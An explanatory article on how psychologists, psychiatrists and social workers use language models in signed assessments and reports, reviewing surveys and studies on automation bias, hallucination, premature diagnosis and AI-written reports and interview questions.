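# Overreliance on language models in expert assessments and reports

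## What is an expert assessment, and when is reliance on a language model too much?

Overreliance on a language model means accepting output that is wrong or unsupported when adequate checking would have shown this. A language model is a system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Well-known products include ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. Any user can overrely on a language model, but when the user is an expert writing an assessment, much of the harm falls on other people.

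An expert assessment is a signed professional opinion on a particular case, based on evidence the expert gathered or reviewed. Someone else then acts on it. For example, a psychiatrist tells a court whether a defendant is fit to stand trial, a surveyor tells a bank what a house is worth, or an engineer tells the owner of a block of flats whether the balconies will hold. The judge, the bank and the owner usually can't redo the work and assume the expert did it, but the expert may now have used a language model for part of it.

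### From referral to signature

In a hypothetical case, a 34-year-old man hits his head in a road accident and sues the other driver. Two years later, he says he can't keep a job because he forgets things. The court asks a psychologist whether he has a lasting memory impairment and, if so, whether the accident caused it.

The psychologist first works out what the court is asking, because if she only establishes that the man is unwell, she hasn't answered the court's question. Even at this stage she can use a language model, by pasting in the letter of instruction and asking for a list of the issues.

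Next, she forms hypotheses. A brain injury would explain the forgetting, but so would depression, strong painkillers, a learning difficulty since childhood, or exaggeration for the sake of the claim. A model can list such explanations in seconds and may include one she would have missed, but its list may also replace her own. In a commentary, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) warns that psychologists who turn to a model's suggestions too early stop forming their own hypotheses.

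Each hypothesis needs different evidence: memory tests for impairment, a mood questionnaire for depression, a test of effort for exaggeration, and questions about school for the childhood difficulty. A model can recommend the tests and draft the interview questions. But if nobody raised the painkillers as a possible explanation, nobody will ask about the dose, and a reader of the finished file will see no sign that the question was missed.

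She interviews the man, his partner and perhaps a former employer, and reads the hospital records, family doctor's notes and school reports, which easily run to several hundred pages. A model can transcribe the interviews, put the documents in order, build a chronology and summarise all the material. Hudon (2026), in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, considers this the most defensible use, because the expert can check the output against the documents.

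Interpretation is harder to check. Suppose the memory scores are low, the mood questionnaire points to depression, and the partner and the employer disagree about when the trouble began. The psychologist has to decide which explanation fits best and how sure she can be. A model will also give a fluent answer, but Hudon finds too little evidence to justify letting it shape such an opinion.

She then drafts the report herself, has a model turn her notes into prose, or has it write the whole report. She reviews the draft against the evidence, perhaps with a colleague or a model that checks for contradictions. Finally, she signs the report. A model cannot do this for her, because her signature means that she adopts every statement in the report and will defend it under cross-examination.

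A psychologist can let a language model decide which tests she gives and which pages she reads, and still write every word of her report herself. Most of the attention goes to the drafting stage, though, probably because ghostwriting is easy to picture.

### What the report has to show

A routine clinical note mainly records what the clinician observed and did. Hudon, a psychiatrist in Montreal, draws on American and Canadian professional guidance to explain how a forensic report (one written for a legal proceeding) differs. It needs an adequate factual foundation, with any gaps documented, and it must separate what the expert verified from what the expert was only told. A reader must be able to follow how the expert got from the data to the conclusion. The report must also state its limits, such as a witness the expert couldn't reach or a claimant who cooperated poorly. The expert is personally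 responsible for the opinion, whichever side is paying. Hudon writes only about psychiatry, but the same requirements seem to apply to a valuation or a structural inspection.

Help from a language model that is harmless in a note can do damage in a report. Leaving a sentence out of a note about a routine visit may do no harm, but in the memory case, leaving out when the forgetting began could reverse the conclusion about causation.

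Unaided experts also fall short of these demands. Hudon cites a 2025 review of forensic psychiatry that found ten cognitive biases across 24 studies, including allegiance bias, the tendency to favour the side that retained the expert. Experts who review the same material also disagree. So a fair test of a model's help compares the work experts produce with it to the work they produce without it.

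### Why fluent text proves little

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build language models. In the first stage of training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model. A typical objective is to predict the next word of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model whenever the prediction is wrong. A later stage rewards answers that human raters prefer and, in fields such as mathematics, answers that a program can verify. When someone then types a prompt, the model computes which words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Nothing in this process requires the case file to support what the model writes. According to the report, the aims of predicting the next word and giving accurate information only partly align.

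Newer systems work through intermediate steps before they answer, and many can search documents. This helps, but readers still cannot tell from the prose alone whether a statement has support. "The claimant first reported memory problems in March" reads just as smoothly whether the date comes from the doctor's notes or the model made it up. A statement or citation that a model invents or produces without support in its sources is called a hallucination. Training may make the problem worse. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that human raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct. A polished account of a brain scan suggests that a human writer understands brain scans, but readers who read a model's text the same way will misjudge it.

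### Reliance, overreliance and underreliance

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish reliance, which is the behaviour of acting on a model's output, from trust, which is an attitude. A psychologist who distrusts machine summaries may still use one the night before a filing deadline, and a colleague who trusts the model may still check every line.

Relying on correct output is not a mistake, and rejecting it is underreliance, which also harms people. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who dismisses an AI system's accurate diagnosis and loses patients who could have lived.

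Overreliance, as defined here, requires that adequate checking would have exposed the error. Suppose the hospital filed another patient's scan under the claimant's name, nothing in the records reveals the mistake, and the model's summary repeats the result. The psychologist compares the summary with the notes, and they match. The finding is wrong, but she hasn't overrelied on the model. If instead the summary dates the first memory complaint to after the accident, but the doctor's notes date it to two years before the accident, opening the notes would have exposed the error.

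Researchers disagree about whether overreliance includes cases where a person who is already wrong accepts equally wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes them because the advice changed nothing, and counts only cases where a person starts with the right answer and switches after receiving wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes an older convention that includes them. The narrower definition is better for measuring a model's influence, but the older one fits signed reports better, because an expert has a duty to check a statement even if she already believed it, and the court receives the same wrong finding either way.

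### Automation bias, anchoring and two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own search for evidence. It leads to errors of commission, in which the expert follows wrong advice from the model, and errors of omission, in which the expert misses something because the model's output did not include it. Automation bias is one cause of overreliance, and a tight deadline can be another.

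*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured the two errors separately, using simple software alerts rather than a language model. In the study, 120 medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated hospital system, and every scenario contained one dangerous prescription. Without alerts, the students missed it in 49% of scenarios. When the software failed to flag the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead, they missed the danger in 78% (omission) and withheld the safe drug in 64%, up from 7% (commission). Accurate alerts cut the missed dangers to 8%. The participants were students, not experienced doctors, but the study shows that one faulty tool can produce both errors in the same task.

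An omission in a draft is a relevant fact from the source material that is missing from the text the model produced. It differs from an expert's error of omission. Suppose a school report records that the claimant, aged nine, couldn't remember simple instructions, and the model's summary of the file leaves this out. The psychologist makes an error if she works from the summary alone and never learns of the fact, but not if she reads the school report anyway and restores it.

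The psychologist can also make this error when the summary is complete and accurate. Suppose the man had an earlier concussion that no record mentions, and the model's list of interview questions includes none about earlier injuries. If she asks only those questions, she may never learn of it.

Anchoring occurs when the first answer a person sees shifts their later judgement towards it, which can happen even if they reject that answer. A surveyor who would have valued a house at £370,000 might see a model's figure of £420,000, think it too high, and settle on £400,000. Her valuation is still £30,000 higher than it would have been without the model. A previous expert's report can have the same effect.

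### One hundred findings

Good average results can hide serious overreliance. In an invented example, a model advises an expert on 100 findings and is right on 90. The expert accepts 88 of the 90 right answers and 7 of the 10 wrong ones. They replace the 3 wrong answers they reject with right ones, and the 2 right answers they reject with wrong ones, so 91 of their findings are right. But adequate checking would have exposed all 10 of the model's errors, including the 7 the expert accepted.

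| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (90) | 88 findings right | 2 findings wrong |
| Model wrong (10) | 7 findings wrong | 3 findings right |

The expert ends up right on 88 + 3 = 91 of 100 findings, compared with 85 when working alone. Six fewer mistakes per hundred is a real gain for the people who depend on the reports, even though the expert accepted 70% of the wrong advice.

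*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends comparing such a result with the scores of the person alone, the AI alone and the best possible combination of the two. Here those scores are 85, 90 and 100, which makes 91 less impressive. The expert's review caught three of the model's errors but introduced two new ones, so it added only one point to the model's score.

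Accuracy alone doesn't show this. A more suspicious expert who rejects all ten wrong pieces of advice and nine of the right ones also scores 91 (81 + 10) but never overrelies. Counting how often people follow the model doesn't show it either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right two-thirds of the time. People who follow two-thirds of its advice can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100% accurate, depending on which advice they follow.

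The totals also don't show how the model affected the expert's judgement. Working alone, the expert may have got all ten of the disputed findings right. In that case, using the model led them to abandon seven correct answers but brought a net gain of 13 elsewhere. Or the expert may have made the same seven mistakes unaided, so the model did no harm there and brought a net gain of six elsewhere. Both possibilities fit 85% before and 91% after. Only a record of the expert's own first answers can distinguish them, which is why 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included designs where people answer before they see the advice.

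Findings also differ in importance, and the seven wrong ones may include the date that decides the case. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of community health workers, treats overreliance as the more serious error for a related reason. A worker who rejects a right answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, but one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. That argument depends on how reliable the fallback is, and in the invented example the fallback is an expert who gets 15 findings in 100 wrong.

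Overreliance isn't always more common than underreliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help passed up correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and followed wrong advice in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. But when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, the rate of following wrong advice rose above 10%.

It is uncertain how far these rates apply to experts, because 20 of the 22 experiments in the review used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to their own expertise. Real reports also don't come as 100 separate findings to accept or reject. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a person can use one sentence of a model's text and drop the next, or reject its conclusion but keep its framing of the problem, and that the usual measures miss this. They concede that the known cases of harm from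 overreliance on language models are still mostly isolated, which they attribute partly to the lack of good ways to measure it.

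## What do professionals use language models for in their assessments?

More than half of US psychologists now use AI tools at work. Much of this use has little to do with assessments, though, and most surveys don't separate help with a signed report from help with an email. They also measure use of "AI", which can include dictation software and risk calculators as well as language models.

The American Psychological Association surveyed 1,742 licensed psychologists in September 2025. According to KPBS's *Psychologists are increasingly using — and worrying about — AI tools, poll finds*, 56% used AI tools in their practices, up from 29% a year earlier. Becker's Behavioral Health's *38% of psychologists fear job loss from AI* reports that 29% used AI monthly and 8% daily. Daily use was more common among US workers overall. Gallup surveyed more than 22,000 of them in autumn 2025, and 12% used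 AI every day, according to North State Journal's *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026).

Among the psychologists who used AI, 52% used it for writing assistance, 33% to generate content, 32% to summarise articles or notes, and 22% for dictation. Only 8% used it for diagnostic support, which is between 4% and 5% of everyone surveyed.

"Writing assistance" could mean fixing the spelling in a letter to a school or drafting the opinion section of a court report. Vaile Wright, who directs the association's work on health care innovation, told KPBS that most psychologists use AI for help with emails, homework assignments and notes, and "maybe with some report writing". The association surveyed only psychologists who treat patients, so it left out those who only do court assessments.

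The National Register of Health Service Psychologists' *Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Practice* (2025) reports an October 2025 survey of 528 people, mostly members of the Register, a US credentialing body. In the previous six months, 56.9% had used AI for work. The most common use was answering work-related questions (39.5% of users), ahead of writing session or progress notes (31.6%) and emails (24.5%). Some users (21.1%) generated recommendations, the part of a report that covers what a school or doctor should do next. The published list of uses doesn't include writing whole reports, but the Register asked members whether this was ethical. Only 30.2% agreed that using AI to write reports was ethical, and 29.2% agreed that using it to interpret data was.

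Swedish psychologists and psychology students also use generative AI most often to find information, learn about a subject and check facts. *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students* (Vernmark and Andersson, 2026) surveyed 1,077 people in January and February 2026. About 30% used generative AI at work every day or every week, and more than a third had never used it there. The sample includes students, so these rates may not hold for experienced assessors.

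Even looking things up with a language model can shape an assessment. Suppose the psychologist in the memory case asks a model which score on a test of effort suggests exaggeration. If the model gives her the wrong cut-off, she may wrongly conclude that the claimant is faking. Using a model to check facts is riskier still if she treats its answer as confirmation.

### Use in assessment reports

The most direct evidence on reports comes from school psychologists, who test children's abilities and advise on the support they need. *AI in Psychoeducational Assessment*, a preprint, describes a national sample of 100 US school psychologists who already used AI at work. Forty-five of them used it for report writing. Of those 45, 69% had it rewrite sections for clarity and 67% had it generate recommendations. Far fewer used it for interpretation or diagnosis, and nobody used it to write an entire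 report.

Because everyone in the sample already used AI, the study can't show how common this is among school psychologists in general. PAR's *From burnout to breakthrough* (2025), a blog post from a company that publishes psychological tests, cites a study in which nearly 70% of school psychologists had used AI in the previous six months. If 45% of those users used it for reports, about three in ten school psychologists would have done so, though this is a rough guess that combines two different samples. Many of the 199 practitioners surveyed in *How are school psychologists using artificial intelligence in 2024?* (2026) hesitated to use AI because of privacy, bias and a lack of professional guidelines.

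The two most popular uses carry different risks. When a model rewrites a paragraph for clarity, the psychologist can compare the result with her original, although "may have contributed" can still turn into "contributed". When a model suggests a new recommendation, she has no original to compare it with, so she has to ask whether the child needs it and whether the test results support it.

Almost all users say they check the model's text. In the sample of school psychologists, 94% of users edited it before using it, and 96.6% of users in the National Register's survey reviewed or edited it before official use. These figures show that few people paste in a model's text unread, but they don't measure how many errors remain, because a psychologist who corrects one typo is counted the same as one who compares every score with the test sheet.

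### Social workers and psychiatrists

Social care staff in Britain already use language models to draft formal assessments. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, studied tools that record and transcribe conversations, then summarise them with a language model, interviewing 39 frontline social workers and senior managers. According to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*, staff use the tools to draft case notes, care plans and statutory (legally required) assessments. One tool was in use in 85 local authorities in early 2025. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, the institute's Imogen Parker (2026) says the tools could let social workers spend more time with people, but warns of serious consequences if nobody reviews the output properly.

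Interviews are good for finding out what people do with a tool, but not how many people do it, and only rough counts of that exist. Community Care's *Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds* (2025) reports that 30% of 861 practitioners polled in 2025 used AI in their daily work, compared with 21% of 713 in September 2024. Respondents chose whether to take part in both polls, so some of the rise may come from different people answering.

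In a presentation on AI in English social work, Blackmore (2026) reports that 40% of social workers had used AI at their employer's direction and 24% had used generative AI without it. A council that counts its software licences will miss the use it didn't direct. Anonymous surveys should pick up more of it, but some workers may not disclose it even there. A third of more than 1,500 British workers in various jobs said they didn't tell their bosses or senior colleagues that they used AI, according to HRreview's *UK workers 'hide AI use and fear its social implications'*.

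*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice* (Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey of American social workers. Of the 1,179 who responded between October 2025 and February 2026, 63.5% had used AI in their current role. The rate was 60.6% in child welfare and 70.4% in justice and corrections, two fields where a judge may read a social worker's report.

In Borah and colleagues' survey of social workers, 32.5% of respondents used AI for "correspondence/reporting", a category that doesn't separate letters to landlords from reports to courts. Clinical documentation came next at 29.1%. Only 4.7% used AI to assess a client's mental health and 4.2% to predict risk. In written comments, some described using it as a starting point for ideas or to look up diagnostic criteria, often adding that they verified the answers. The two government departments and the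 professional association that distributed the survey could reach many social workers, but people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply.

Psychiatrists seem to use AI less. *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (American Psychiatric Association, 2026) reports that most of the more than 2,000 respondents in the United States and Canada did not use AI in their practice in early 2026. The most common uses were clinical notes (26%) and administrative tasks (16%). The association surveyed its practising members in general, and forensic psychiatrists may behave differently. They have more to gain from a model because they write longer reports, but they also face cross-examination on what they write.

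None of these percentages applies to surveyors, engineers or consultants. Surveyors base their reports on measurements and comparable sales, and much of a report may follow a standard form. Consultants often write in teams, so the person who signs a report may not know which colleague used a model.

Surveys also depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. When researchers have thousands of similar texts, such as scientific peer reviews, they can instead look for words that models use unusually often and estimate the share of the text that models wrote. This works better for a large collection than for a single review. It also misses reviewers who ask a model what is wrong with a paper and then write up the answer in their own words.

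### Why experts use them, and what they gain

Much of this work is writing. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that social workers spend at least 68% of their time on text-based activity. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews also point to tight budgets and staff shortages. *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* (Roca, Zangri and colleagues, 2026) lists heavy caseloads, long waiting lists and growing reporting requirements as pressures on psychologists. Early-career psychologists may feel these pressures most. In the American Psychological Association's survey, 51% of them felt burned out, compared with 16% of late-career psychologists.

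People waiting for an assessment can also benefit when reports are finished sooner. A child may not get extra help at school until the report is done, and a claimant may wait months for a court date. Experts who write in a second language have another good reason to use a model, since it can correct grammar that might distract a judge from a sound opinion.

Experts also have a financial incentive to use language models, especially when they earn a fixed fee per report. NovoPsych's *Are AI Psychological and Psychiatric Reports Accurate?*, published by a company that sells an AI report-writing tool, gives an Australian example. A psychiatrist who saves 45 minutes on the report for a publicly funded assessment gains time worth roughly $400, or about $60,000 a year at three reports a week. These are a vendor's rough estimates, but the article also acknowledges that the savings create a moral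 hazard.

The memory case shows the hazard. Suppose the file runs to 400 pages and the psychologist would need more than 13 hours to read it, at two minutes a page. A model can summarise it in minutes. If she then spends five hours checking the summary against the records, she still saves a working day, but she saves nearly two if she only skims the summary, and her fee is the same either way.

Most published figures for time saved are users' own estimates rather than measurements. Users in the National Register's survey reported saving an average of 3.89 hours a week, but the median was two hours, so some users reported saving much more than most. School psychologists who used AI for reports estimated that they saved 6.3 hours a week (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 8.1), about double the figure for those who used it only for other tasks. This doesn't prove that reports offer the biggest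 savings, since people who use AI for reports may have more reports to write.

Claims of larger time savings have weaker support. Roca and colleagues, who present their own AI tool, mention preliminary industry reports and early studies in which AI scribes cut the time spent on notes by 40% to 60%. ADASS's *Why social care professionals are leading the way in purposeful AI adoption* describes a complex social care assessment whose write-up used to take two to three hours and now takes less than 30 minutes. This is one assessment, and the write-up may have been quick because the social worker checked it thoroughly and found little to fix, or because she barely checked it.

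Language models almost certainly save some time, but it is less clear who benefits. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that most councils' evaluations focus on measures such as time saved on paperwork or the number of cases handled. If a manager responds to faster drafting by assigning more cases, the social worker has no extra time to check the drafts.

### When 249 psychologists compared the reports

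*Human vs. Machine* (Lockwood, Farmer and colleagues, 2025) asked 249 licensed US psychologists to judge the quality of reports written by people and by ChatGPT-4. The reports described four fictional children, one each with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), intellectual disability, depression and anxiety. According to NovoPsych, the human writers and the model received the same mock test results and instructions, and each psychologist rated one human report and one model report without knowing which was which. The researchers varied what raters saw across eight conditions so that report order would not favour either kind.

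The psychologists rated six qualities. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two kinds of report were equally good.

| Quality | Higher ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | Human | p = 0.036 |
| Readability | Neither | 3.77 out of 5 for humans, 3.75 for the model |
| Writing style | Human | p = 0.026 |
| Organisation | Human | p = 0.042 |
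| Summary | Human | 65% of raters found the human summary average or better, 52% the model's |
| Recommendations | Model | 73% found the model's average or better, 55% the human ones; p < 0.001 |

The human advantage in style, organisation and overall quality was small. A strict correction for six comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.008. If the published values are uncorrected, those three results would miss that threshold, while the model's lead in recommendations would easily meet it. When asked to choose, 49% of the psychologists preferred the human report, 36% the model's and 15% neither. Only 49.6% would have been comfortable signing the human report, and only 43.1% the model's.

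The human writers took an average of two and a half hours per report, and the model took 91.5 seconds. The model's time includes no checking, because nobody corrected its reports before the psychologists rated them. An expert who reviewed the model's draft would take longer than the model alone, but might produce a better report than either the model or the human writers did. The researchers used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 and warned that their findings would soon be out of date. Current models would probably do better, perhaps especially on the summaries.

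The study's main limitation, which a newer model would not fix, is that the raters judged a text without a real child to compare it with. They could tell that a recommendation was specific and sensible for a child with ADHD, but not whether the school had already tried it or whether the child's inattention came from poor sleep. A specific recommendation reads better than a vague one even when it is wrong for the child. The limitation matters most for recommendations, where the model did best and where two-thirds of the school psychologists who use AI for reports already use it.

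British psychiatric trainees did better than an AI-assisted application on a related task, writing case formulations, which explain how a patient's problems arose and how they fit together. In *A comparison of the quality of integrated case formulations*, the trainees scored 8.3 points higher on a rating scale, mainly because their formulations had better content. The two were about equal at tying the material together. Even so, the assessor correctly identified who had produced a formulation only 58.3% of the time, so the weaker content apparently didn't make the AI's formulations easy to recognize.

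Lockwood and colleagues also gave the model and the human writers an easier job than most experts have. They built each mock case to meet the criteria for a particular diagnosis, so the data pointed to an answer, and neither the model nor the humans had to decide which tests to give or whom to interview. In the memory case, the witnesses disagree, and the psychologist may have to ask more questions.

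## How can a model change which tests are given and which questions are asked?

In Lockwood and colleagues' comparison, each fictional child came with a set of test results. In a real referral, the psychologist must choose the tests and questions. If a language model helps her choose, it also influences which evidence her report contains.

An assessor describes the case to the model, leaving out whatever she doesn't know or doesn't think to mention. The model then lists likely explanations, probably starting with the ones people most often give for similar cases, because it produces text that is likely to follow from her description. She picks tests and questions that examine those explanations. Because the results bear only on what she tested, they can count against an explanation on the list, but they won't point to a missing one unless the person being assessed happens to bring it up.

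All of this can happen even when the model makes no false statements, every explanation it lists is reasonable, and every test is sound. Clinicians also narrow their search without a model. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* describes how clinicians with a hypothesis in mind ask questions and order tests that would confirm it, and neglect the alternatives.

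### One restless child, two explanations

Suppose a school refers a nine-year-old girl who doesn't listen, loses her things and can't sit still, and the cause is either attention deficit or trauma, but not both. Based on the referral alone, attention deficit is 1.5 times as likely as trauma. These prior odds of 1.5 give attention deficit a probability of 60%.

The psychologist describes the girl to a model, which suggests attention deficit and recommends a rating scale for the teacher to fill in. The girl's score is high. The likelihood ratio determines how much this score should change the psychologist's mind. It is the share of children with attention deficit who score high divided by the share of children with trauma who do. If those shares are 90% and 60%, the ratio is only 1.5, because traumatised children are often restless and inattentive too. Multiplying the earlier odds of 1.5 by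 this ratio gives new odds of 2.25, or a probability of 69%.

The model didn't suggest an interview about frightening experiences, and the psychologist doesn't hold one. Suppose such an interview comes out positive for 80% of children with trauma and 20% of children with attention deficit. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 and would have lowered the probability of attention deficit to 36%. A negative result has a ratio of 4 and would have raised it to 90%. (This assumes that, among children with the same condition, the rating score doesn't predict the interview result.)

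The same figures for 1,000 such referrals look like this:

| | Attention deficit | Trauma | Probability of attention deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All referrals | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| High score | 540 | 240 | 69% |
| High score, positive interview | 108 | 192 | 36% |
| High score, negative interview | 432 | 48 | 90% |

Without the interview, the psychologist's best choice is to conclude attention deficit for all 780 high scorers, and she is wrong about 240 of them. With the interview, she concludes trauma if it is positive and attention deficit if it is negative, and she is wrong about 108 + 48 = 156. Her error rate among high scorers falls from 31% to 20%.

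The 69% is the right figure for the evidence she has, and a report that gave it and said that trauma had not been tested for would be honest. A more typical report would state that the teacher's ratings were high and that the results are consistent with attention deficit. Both statements are true, even for the 240 traumatised children, so she would find no errors if she checked the report against the rating form.

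To find the gap, she has to ask what else could produce a high score. Adequate checking includes that question, and asking it would have shown her that the model's list was incomplete. So accepting the list without asking the question is overreliance and leads to an error of omission.

How much the missing interview matters depends on the other tests. If the rating scale had a likelihood ratio of 20, a high score would raise the probability of attention deficit to 97%, and even a positive interview would leave it at 88%, so the conclusion would not change. A missing test matters most when the tests the psychologist gave can't distinguish between the explanations.

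### When GPT-4 wrote the questions

In *GPT-4 generated psychological reports in psychodynamic perspective*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write psychological reports and most of the questions they were based on. They recruited ten people with recurring relationship problems, who each described their problem in more than 150 words. GPT-4 generated 14 questions from each description. The researchers added six questions about the client's father and mother, which they considered essential and asked everyone. The clients answered all 20 questions by email, again in more than 150 words each, which took at least four hours. GPT-4 then used each client's answers to write a report covering, among other things, the client's inner conflicts, defence mechanisms and strengths.

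Seven professors of psychiatry from different hospitals each rated all ten reports without knowing that a model had written them. For all five parts of the report, the median rating was "similar to the level I had inferred". Between 13% and 20% of the ratings were "slightly better", and none were "much better". In 57 of 70 ratings (81%), the professors agreed that the 20 questions were appropriate.

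These ratings are good, but they can't show whether an important question was missing, because the professors never met the clients and formed their own views from the same 20 answers. If nobody had asked a client about alcohol, the professors would have known nothing about his drinking, and a report that left it out could still have matched their view of him. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that professors who met the clients and chose their own questions might have produced much better formulations.

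The professors also rated the 20 questions as a set, so some of their approval may have been for the six written by humans. Because the researchers wrote the questions about parents, the study can't show whether GPT-4 would have asked them. With ten clients and unvalidated questionnaires, the study is only a pilot, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

The clients answered a fixed list of questions, so nobody could follow up on their answers. A psychologist who hears "things got worse after my brother left" can ask why he left. Kim and colleagues first tried having GPT-4 hold a live conversation, but found that it didn't explore conflicts deeply enough or return to relevant things the client had said earlier.

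When a child is interviewed, a badly worded question can produce a false answer. Interviewers should use open invitations such as "Tell me what happened" as much as possible, and avoid questions that offer an answer, such as "Did he hit you?" In *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and 60 psychologists 100 written excerpts from interviews and asked for the next question. GPT-4 wrote an open invitation 67.8% of the time, compared with 5.4% for the psychologists. The psychologists offered options in 31.4% of their questions, and GPT-4 did so in 3.7%.

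The result reversed when GPT-4 conducted a whole ten-minute interview with a simulated child. It averaged 8.69 recommended questions and 17.69 that guidelines advise against, while professionals averaged 18.75 and 6.81. In this simulation, a bad question could create false evidence. If an interviewer asked a child with no history of abuse whether her father had hurt her, the software might return "yes".

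About a third of GPT-4's questions were of the recommended kind, compared with nearly three-quarters of the professionals'. Many of the professionals had received feedback on earlier practice interviews. Also, software classified GPT-4's questions while people classified the professionals', and the two methods agreed only 76.5% of the time in a check. But misclassification alone probably can't explain a gap that large.

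With real children, the loss of follow-up questions did less harm. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025), 78 children aged six to eight watched a video. An untrained adult then questioned some of them, and a researcher read out questions from ChatGPT to the others. The adults asked more follow-up questions, but ChatGPT drew out about as much correct information and less false information with fewer questions. These children only had to recall a video, and a child who is afraid to talk about something at home may need many more follow-up questions. Untrained adults are also a weak comparison for a model meant to help professionals.

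### Models that stop too early

A model that recommends tests should recognise when it doesn't have enough information to name a diagnosis. Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, tested this with 1,048 case notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. They divided each note into up to five sections, starting with the presenting symptoms, followed by the history and examinations. Two psychiatrists marked the earliest section at which they had enough information to make a diagnosis. The researchers then showed each of nine models the sections one at a time, stopping when it committed to a diagnosis.

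Under a neutral prompt, most of the diagnoses came too early, and the early ones were less accurate than those made on time. When the models had seen only the presenting symptoms and the psychiatrists thought this wasn't enough, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for more information in over half of cases, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than 10%.

When the models were explicitly told to ask for missing information and to withhold a diagnosis if necessary, they made far fewer premature diagnoses. However, they also failed to diagnose many cases that the psychiatrists considered clear enough. A psychologist who adds such an instruction to her prompt can expect some unnecessary caution.

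Models that stop gathering evidence too early could often have made the right diagnosis if they had waited for more. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) took cases where a model had stopped too soon and given a wrong diagnosis, and supplied evidence up to the point where it was sufficient. The models then ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49.2% to 78.4% of these cases, depending on the model. A model may therefore help an expert by correctly interpreting a test it would never have recommended, but only if someone thinks of the test first.

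Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested 32 models on 20 complex blood cancer cases. Over three rounds, the models had to request information one item at a time before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The best model scored 68.1% overall. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds, but only 26% in the last, which included genetic results needed to choose a treatment. Models that obtained more of the information tended to score higher (r = 0.69), although stronger models may be better at both requesting information and interpreting it.

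When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, it was still not fully right by the last round in 65.6% of cases, partly because the last round required a more specific diagnosis. The models varied widely, with Claude Opus 4.5 correcting all six of its early errors and Qwen3 Next 80B correcting one of 14.

An expert who reads a model's well-argued case for one diagnosis can't tell how much evidence the model never requested. Braitsch and colleagues scored the written reasoning of 17 models on a scale designed for doctors, and 91.1% of it reached the threshold for high quality, though models with better reasoning tended to be more accurate.

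The right explanation may also be missing from the options a model is given. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 500 multiple-choice medical questions. Five leading models still picked one of the remaining options in 55% to 81% of cases. Prompts that stressed safety lowered these rates but didn't solve the problem. By analogy, a psychologist who asks whether a child has attention deficit or anxiety may get a confident choice between the two when the right explanation is trauma.

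All these studies tested models working alone on medical cases. Newer models did better in Braitsch and colleagues' study, and developers have released stronger ones since, so current systems may stop early less often. An expert who notices that a model has stopped too soon can also overrule it.

### Familiar tests and unusual people

A model will probably favour tests that many people have written about, because those tests appear most often in its training text. This is an inference from how models work, and there seems to be no good data on which tests they recommend to assessors. Favouring well-known tests would often be harmless, because they tend to have known error rates and published norms (the scores of a comparison group), and opposing experts will know how to interpret them.

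Problems begin when the person differs from the comparison group. Suppose the claimant in the memory case grew up speaking Tigrinya and learned English at 25. In a common memory test, the psychologist reads out a list of English words and the claimant repeats as many as he can. A low score could mean that his memory is poor or that he doesn't know some of the words, and comparing his score with those of native speakers wouldn't show which. If he also injured his hand in the accident, a timed drawing test would partly measure how well he can use it. The psychologist probably knows all this, but if she leaves his first language and his injury out of the prompt, the model can't take them into account when it recommends tests.

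She might then ask the model to translate the word list. This fixes one problem, but the Tigrinya words may be easier or harder to remember, and the English norms no longer apply. Villarreal-Zegarra, Paredes-Gonzales and García-Serna (2026) explain in *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* that comparing groups requires evidence that a test measures the same thing in the same way in each of them. A fluent translation doesn't provide that evidence. They also warn that a model's account of what a test should measure can favour dominant languages and narrow cultural views. They see a use for models in suggesting culturally adapted or simpler wording, provided that experts review it and try it out on people first.

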